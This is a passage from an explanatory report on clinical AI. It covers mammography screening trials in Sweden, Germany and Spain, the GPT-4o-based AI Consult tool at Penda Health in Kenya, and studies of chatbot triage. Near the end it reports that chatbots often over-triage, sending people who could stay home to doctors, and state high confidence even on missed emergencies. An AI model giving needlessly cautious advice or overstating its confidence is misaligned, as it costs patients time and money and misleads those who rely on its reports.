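AI-supported screening required 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Sánchez reports a reduction of 44.2% in the full trial. Lång's team estimated that this would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour, but did not measure the time. The actual saving may be smaller, because most of the readings AI eliminated were of easy images. In Germany, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged normal, compared with 67 on the others.

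### Why the trial did not show a 12% reduction in interval cancers

A method that nearly halves the work can be worth adopting even if it finds no more cancers, provided it doesn't miss many more. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), therefore defined success as non-inferiority, meaning an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher than with double reading. To claim superiority, the researchers needed a rate that was significantly lower, both statistically and clinically.

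*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers respectively. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The upper end of that interval, 1.18, is below the limit of 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its test. But the interval also includes 1.00, which would mean no difference, and is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 41% of such trials.

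Many reports nevertheless presented the 12% difference as an established effect. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) put it in the headline, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) stated that AI-assisted screening had achieved the reduction. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) described "significant decreases". A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

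The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying types. It had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 interval cancers that were larger or more advanced (stage T2 or above), compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues report these figures descriptively, without claiming that they show an effect.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). The difference in sensitivity is significant even though the difference in interval cancers is not, because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers are found at screening. Sánchez reports that radiologists in the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000, and dividing 6.4 by the sum of 6.4 and 1.55 gives the sensitivity of 80.5%. If the interval cancer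 rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and it would appear even if none of those cancers would ever have caused symptoms.

### No human reader for low-risk images in Spain

Since radiologists found so few cancers in low-scoring images, a programme could save more work by leaving those images unread. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect by assuming that nobody had read the images tagged normal. Compared with the control group, radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings and made 15.0% fewer recalls, and still found 16.7% more cancers.

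*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results of AITIC, a Spanish trial that tested this approach in 31,301 women in Córdoba. Like the Swedish trial, it used Transpara. It had a paired design, with both strategies applied to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI strategy, no radiologist read images with a Transpara score below 8, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, which reproduces the trial's registration.

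This design tests both strategies on the same cancers, so differences between the women can't explain a difference between the strategies. And because the standard strategy covered every image, no woman in the trial had to rely on the software alone.

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the cancer detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But recalls rose by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recall. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% without the AI strategy and 5.5% with it, but mistakenly says that recall was non-inferior. For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy therefore led to about seven more recalls and one more cancer diagnosis.

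The increases in detection and recall both came from standard digital mammography, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about 13 more women per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers, detection and recall hardly changed, while the workload still fell by 65.5%. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might save as much work without recalling more women, but it would probably not find more cancers.

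The paired design also let researchers count cancers in images that the AI strategy left unread, because the standard readers could still find them. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and the standard strategy missed 54. For ten of the 11 (91%), only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, so these tumours were probably hard to see.

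Those counts would mean the AI strategy found 43 more cancers, but the published detection rates imply only about 30 more. Perhaps the 11 are only the cancers in the unread images, and radiologists using AI missed about a dozen others in images they did read. In that case, finding the 11 took two readings of each of roughly 20,000 images. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 72 hours of radiologists' time per cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they would otherwise do with the time.

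The paired design can't show what would have happened to the women whose cancers only one strategy found, because doctors presumably treated them. Some of the 54 cancers might have become interval cancers, and others might have stayed harmless. Cancers that both strategies missed will appear only in later follow-up.

Hospitals can't simply adopt the Spanish design. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous reading. In the Swedish design, a radiologist makes the final decision on every image, which Lång and colleagues see as a practical way to meet legal requirements.

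### Whether the extra cancers mattered

In all three countries, AI raised detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) or other in situ cancers by a larger percentage than detection of invasive cancers. DCIS consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive, but others never would, and a woman with one of those gains nothing from surgery or radiotherapy.

In Germany, the corrected detection rate for DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, an increase of 68% (interval 30% to 117%). The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase of 8% that could be due to chance (interval −4% to 21%). DCIS accounts for more than half of the additional cancers. Among invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found 30% more of the lowest grade and 29% fewer of the highest, the opposite of what screening should do if the aim is to find dangerous tumours. In Sweden's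 safety analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ. ScreenPoint Medical reports that the Spanish AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers and 10.1% more invasive ones.

Older software for marking mammograms had a similar problem. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which it increased detection of in situ cancers by 34% but did not increase detection of invasive cancers. It also caused more false alarms. Lång and colleagues suspect that newer AI may still be too sensitive to calcifications, the small mineral deposits that are a typical sign of in situ cancer.

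The Swedish trial provides the best evidence so far on what would have happened to the additional cancers if they had not been found. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If these estimates are right, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. They might have been found then, possibly at a later stage, or they might never have caused harm.

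The European position paper considers the extra cancers a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but early detection and overdiagnosis would both produce many small tumours that have not spread. Later screening rounds should help distinguish the two. If AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should remain to be found in the next round, and the detection rate should fall back. If the rate stays high over several rounds, overdiagnosis becomes more likely.

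Sánchez points out that none of the three Swedish analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. They also didn't test the parts of the design separately, so nobody knows how much of the result came from the marks on the images and how much from telling radiologists the score.

### Vendors and local conditions

The companies selling the software were involved to different degrees. Vara's employees helped write the PRAIM paper, and the company monitored the predictions during the study and updated its AI models three times. The researchers published their anonymized data and code, so others can check the corrections. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded MASAI and had no role in its design or analysis, though ScreenPoint Medical provided technical support. AITIC's sponsor was a research institute in Córdoba, but a ScreenPoint employee co-wrote an earlier study by the same group, *Impact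 of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023). The counts of missed cancers in AITIC come from ScreenPoint's own summary.

The effect on recall varied widely between programmes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a Danish programme in which AI-assisted reading reduced recalls by 20.5% and readings by 33.5%, while finding one more cancer per 1,000 women. In another Swedish study, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI reduced recalls by 4% and raised detection by 4%. In Spain, recalls rose by almost 15%. To know how many women it will recall, a programme therefore has to test the software with its own machines, radiologists and reading rules.

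Radiologists' experience may matter most when only one person reads an image. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and those with two years or less could not read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely too much on the software once they believe it is safe. Programmes with a severe shortage of radiologists have the most to gain from single reading, but they may also have to assign it to less experienced readers, who followed wrong suggestions most often in Dratsch's experiment.

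## A language model that interrupts clinicians only when it sees an error

The German mammography safety net checks radiologists' decisions about one type of image. AI Consult, which the clinic chain Penda Health uses in Kenya, applies the same idea to most of a primary care visit, from the patient's history to the prescription. It runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Written instructions, called prompts, specify what the model checks and how serious a problem must be before it interrupts the clinician.

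Penda's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi are open day and night and receive about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and often has no specialist to consult. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

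Penda had already tried fixed rules. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of Penda introducing these rules, alongside other efforts to improve care. But the rules covered only some common conditions, and Penda hoped a language model could check the rest.

### The version that clinicians had to request

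Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. To use it, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a management plan.

Korom's team reports that use of this version reached about 60% of visits. Computer logs suggest that this took a long time. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found 46.8% use for July to September 2024, although seven clinics had passed 60% by September.

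Some clinicians told Obong'o's team that they consulted the tool only when a case was complex or unclear. This is a weakness in any system that waits for a request, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. Requesting advice also interrupted the visit.

Clinicians often did not act on advice even when they had asked for it. In the safety study, Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the tool and found that its advice had changed nothing in 62% of them. In 118 visits, the advice fully or partly removed a risk in the clinician's original notes. In another 362, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice. Clinicians therefore acted on helpful advice about a quarter of the time (the paper's figure, counted slightly differently, is 22%).

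The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of them (58%). Harmful advice seems to have been more persuasive than good advice, but part of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. Most of the 37 most serious cases, when the researchers re-examined them, involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored the tool in such a case would count as having followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually meant changing something.

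Penda's quality team had earlier found no harmful advice in 100 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, the team would have been expected to find about eight cases, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

### Checks that run in the background

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically rather than on request. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field and moves to another, the record software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers. Separate prompts cover vital signs and the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Each reply contains a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

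| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on |

As with tiered drug alerts, only the most serious level, red, interrupts the clinician. They can acknowledge a red alert and leave the plan unchanged, so it is not a hard stop.

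In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The child's blood test showed anaemia, which the clinician had not listed. After a red alert flagged the omission, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis so that the child could be treated for it.

Penda first considered running the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Checking after each field gives the advice earlier, but the replies have to be fast. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and had to rewrite some of the software when simultaneous requests from many clinics slowed the system down. After that, replies took less than three seconds on average.

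The green checkmark, a late addition, tells clinicians that the check has finished. Without it, clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming.

A fault in the trigger caused a worse problem during testing. If a red alert about the vital signs appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field, so the software sent the unfinished notes for checking. The model flagged them as incomplete with another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge, and the cycle could repeat. Engineers fixed this by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a new check.

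### Thresholds written in words

Unlike the mammography software, AI Consult has no numerical score to set a threshold on. Penda instead described each colour in the prompts and added worked examples.

In the prompt for clinical notes, red is for serious contradictions and for omissions that prevent a proper diagnosis. The example is a four-year-old with a severe headache and a temperature of 39°C, whose notes don't mention a check for signs of meningitis. The yellow example is a woman with lower abdominal pain whose notes omit urinary symptoms and menstrual history. In the treatment prompt, antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness are red, and a cough syrup of doubtful value is yellow.

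Penda relaxed its criteria for some red alerts after clinicians tried the tool. Early versions often gave a red alert for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to request, but clinicians would have had to change how they wrote notes drastically to include them all. Penda kept the red alert for notes with no vital signs, but instructed the model not to use it for missing "tangential information", such as the sexual history of a patient with a mild sore throat.

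OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes another unhelpful alert, which appeared when a child's blood pressure was missing, even though Penda does not routinely measure it in children. Penda's staff also changed the prompts so that the tool would stop asking for tests its clinics could not do.

Prompts make it easy to correct local errors without retraining a model. Clinicians had complained that the first version misclassified Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic, so the new treatment prompt explains what it is.

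But a threshold written in words can contradict itself. The published prompt for vital signs lists a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level under yellow, and a later line makes it red. The effect of changing a written threshold is also harder to predict. With a numerical score, a hospital can move the threshold and count how many more alerts past records would have triggered. To learn the effect of rewording a prompt, it has to run the new wording on those records.

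### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software checked their notes but hid the results. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579. All but one of the 18 authors worked at Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who judged the care.

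Those 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results for visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
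|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The doctors found treatment errors in about half of visits even with the tool, so their standard was strict. It counted omissions, such as missing advice to the patient, as errors.

The reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult encourages longer notes, and by the end of the study a typical note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Errors fell most in history-taking, which fits that explanation. But clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicine less often, which longer notes cannot easily explain.

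The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the doctors did not know which group a visit belonged to, their disagreement would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

The study also shows how well the colours identified mistakes. For each category, the table gives the share of visits with an error, by the colour of the last check.

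| Last colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were much more common after red than after green. For tests, the colour did not predict errors. The doctors found errors in a third of the treatment plans that ended with a green checkmark, so a clinician who takes green as approval will sometimes be wrong. The study did not measure whether the checkmark made clinicians less careful.

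### Coaching and learning

The tool made little difference in the first month. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was red. This share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% (interval −3.0% to 11.1%), which could be due to chance.

Penda then began to coach clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and managers told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The software was also becoming faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

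Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Because these checks come before the clinician receives advice on that category, the fall suggests that clinicians were avoiding some mistakes without help. It could also mean that they had learned what to write to satisfy the software. Penda could test these explanations by switching the tool off for some of these clinicians and having doctors observe their consultations.

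Even at the end of the study, the tool interrupted clinicians with a red alert in more than a third of visits, a far higher rate than the German mammography software's. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue, though all 36 who answered a survey about the tool thought it improved their care. Another 21 with access did not reply.

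Staff reported 12 safety incidents during the study. Penda's review found none in which the advice caused harm, but two patients died after the software generated red alerts that might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the software had recommended oxygen. The infant's clinician was in the AI group, but red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

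### The randomized trial

A largely separate team then tested whether the tool helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Three of the 15 authors were Penda staff who had also worked on the 2025 study, and two of them hold stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

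The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, having a missed diagnosis, and dying. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

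Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled out a worthwhile one. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital.

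### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw percentages are slightly worse with AI, but the adjusted result favours it. The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse.

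An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

AI reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because most of the patients in the AI group attended clinic A, where failures are common.

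The trial's statistical model mainly compares patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so a few clinicians with many failures affect its result less than they affect the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal or give failure rates for each clinic, so it is unclear how much each adjustment contributed.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, especially where there were few failures. The adjusted result is still a better guide to the tool's effect than the raw figures, which mix that effect with differences between clinics.

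News reports used different figures. NPR described a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Both describe an uncertain result correctly, but someone who read only one could get the wrong idea of which group did better.

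### Better notes and underused advice

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes.

The specific treatment decisions the researchers checked did not improve in the same way. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group, and correct antibiotic use was no more common with AI. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not improve measurably either. Some of these groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. Antibiotic costs were about 15 cents lower per patient with AI. That saving is more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but the 4 cents does not include building and maintaining the software.

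The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them, mostly so in another 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged that 71.6% of their decisions to follow or not follow it were unjustified.

| How far the clinician followed the advice | Alerts | Decision judged unjustified |
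|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Not at all | 232 | 214 (92%) |

Most of the unjustified decisions therefore came from clinicians who had acted on part of the advice. The panel evidently thought they should have acted on the rest as well.

This is the opposite of the usual finding for drug interaction alerts, where reviewers of individual cases tend to agree with the clinicians who override them. AI Consult's alerts take account of the patient's symptoms and test results, so they should be more relevant than a warning that appears whenever two prescribed drugs interact. But the reviewers could see the model's advice, which may have influenced their judgment, and they worked from the notes without seeing the patient.

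Advice can also be safe and appropriate but not worth a busy clinician's time. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the others were seldom wrong. If many clinicians agree, the panel's 92% overstates how much useful advice they are ignoring. It would help to know how many of the rejected recommendations would have changed the patient's treatment and how many would only have made the note more complete.

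### Why patients may not have done better

The simplest explanation is that serious problems are rare in primary care. Many patients have colds and other illnesses that pass without treatment. In the 2025 study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of visits, but in the trial, treatment failed in only one in 50. So most of what the doctors counted as errors caused no detectable harm within two weeks.

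If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI prevented 13% of them, the same share as in the 2025 study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial had enough patients to detect a drop to 1%. Detecting the smaller drop would take roughly 130,000 patients, with the same allowance for differences between clinicians. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000.

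Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The diagnosis may matter a great deal to the boy, but its benefit might not have shown up two weeks later.

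Patients can judge worse care more favourably. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they wanted. A clinician who correctly withholds an antibiotic might therefore see more patients return with unresolved symptoms, which could count as treatment failure in the trial.

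The control group may also have been unusually good. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics. If some clinicians in the control group had used AI Consult in that study, anything they learned from the tool would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so clinics with less supervision might benefit more from AI Consult.

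Finally, advice cannot help patients if clinicians do not act on it. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, and in the 2025 study the tool had little effect before coaching began. Penda could send unresolved red alerts to a senior clinician, as the Penn hospitals had a pharmacist call prescribers about warfarin. But Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, and even with coaching, a fifth of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Senior staff would have about 200 cases a day to review, so Penda would first need a stricter definition of red or a way to identify the alerts most likely to affect the patient.

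## Chatbots that advise patients directly

At Penda's clinics, a clinician reads each alert and decides what to do for the patient. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home usually has nobody in that role. The title of Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) suggests that many people do this. Many of them want to know whether they need a doctor. If the chatbot tells them to see one, it does not send their case to a doctor, and they may be unable or unwilling to go.

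Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A chatbot under-triages when it advises someone to wait who needs care sooner, which can be fatal. It over-triages when it advises someone to seek care sooner than necessary. Over-triage wastes patients' time and money, as it did for the Thai patients who had to travel after a failed eye photograph, and it takes appointments from people who need them more. A more cautious chatbot will miss fewer emergencies, but it will also send more healthy people to a doctor unless it gets better at telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones.

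### How ChatGPT Health sorted cases

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from 9 to 11 January, and their log records the underlying model as GPT-5 mini with reasoning. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

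The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. They varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether the message included a remark that played down the symptoms. This produced 960 prompts. For each prompt, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had used medical guidelines to decide the correct level. For half of the prompts, they accepted either of two neighboring levels. The table covers the other 480.

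| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |

The 51.6% figure received most of the attention, but it comes from only two scenarios. One was an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved. The other was early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In several of them, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

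The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 of those responses. Across all six scenarios, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot misses emergencies in practice, because that depends on how many real emergencies resemble the asthma case and how many resemble a stroke.

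Over-triage was more common but milder. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent no one without an emergency to the emergency room, and that it typically erred by recommending a doctor's appointment to someone who only needed rest. Among patients who could have stayed at home, 34.4% got advice that was too urgent when the message included test results and vital signs, compared with 95.3% when it didn't. Most people at home have no recent test results, so the higher figure may be closer to ordinary use, although it is based on only four scenarios.

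If 1,000 people asked for advice, of whom 700 could stay at home and 20 needed emergency care, the chatbot would recommend about 450 unnecessary appointments at the overall rates in this test. It would under-triage three or four of the emergencies if they resembled the full set of six scenarios, or about ten if they resembled the two difficult ones. False alarms would far outnumber missed cases, as they do with alerts for a rare disease.

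ChatGPT Health was also supposed to display a suicide hotline message to users at high risk. The published counts suggest that the message appeared erratically, although Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The message appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients who had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) to the others. In one scenario with an identified method, it appeared every time when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but never when the same prompt also included normal medical data, such as irrelevant laboratory results.

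### OpenAI's reply and what the answer format changes

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study gave a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. According to Medical Economics, it also argued that ChatGPT Health is built for longer conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The researchers had ruled this out by telling the chatbot to choose a level of urgency even if it would normally ask for more information.

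Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave these models the same 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and other details. They also had the vignettes rewritten in words a patient might use, and a physician checked that the medical facts were unchanged. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

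| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | One of four letters | 20.8% |

The most natural format therefore produced the worst score, contrary to OpenAI's argument. But the score depends heavily on how the researchers converted a paragraph of advice into one of four levels. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The two language models that judged the answers often classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", so it counted as a missed emergency. A physician who reviewed two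 of the free-text answers to these vignettes considered them safe and appropriate.

About 60% of all the free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Such answers leave the decision to the patient. That can work well for someone who owns a ketone meter and knows how to use it, but someone who stops reading after "be seen today" may miss the most important part. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not let the conversation continue, and they call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment in this research. Until someone runs that test, OpenAI's claim that follow-up questions would fix these errors is plausible but unproven.

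Even that experiment would not test how people use a chatbot. The original vignettes contain details that few patients would think to supply, such as the exact number of inhaler doses. As Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, real patients may describe sensations indirectly, mix up symptoms or dwell on irrelevant ones. The user has to mention the right facts, the chatbot has to ask for the rest, and the user has to understand the advice and act on it. If any of these steps fails, a model that does very well on complete vignettes can still be of little use. Measuring this effect requires studies in which lay people use the chatbot themselves, such as the randomized study of medical scenarios by Bean and colleagues at Oxford.

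### Psychiatric emergencies and newer models

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it covers only psychiatric problems. Each chatbot received a message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained everything needed to judge the urgency.

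The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognized that the patient was deteriorating badly, but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. Of their 786 mistakes across all levels of urgency, 763 overstated the urgency. When a patient needed to be seen within a week, the chatbots recommended that timeframe only 19.6% of the time.

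This tradeoff is defensible if missed emergencies are much worse than unnecessary visits, although a health service that had to assess all those patients within a day or two might disagree. The correct levels are also less certain than these percentages imply. When 50 clinicians rated the cases, pairs of them agreed on the level only 63% of the time.

The chatbots also had to state their confidence, which was high for 95.6% of their answers, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A system that handed a case to a clinician only when the chatbot's stated confidence was low would have caught none of these emergencies.

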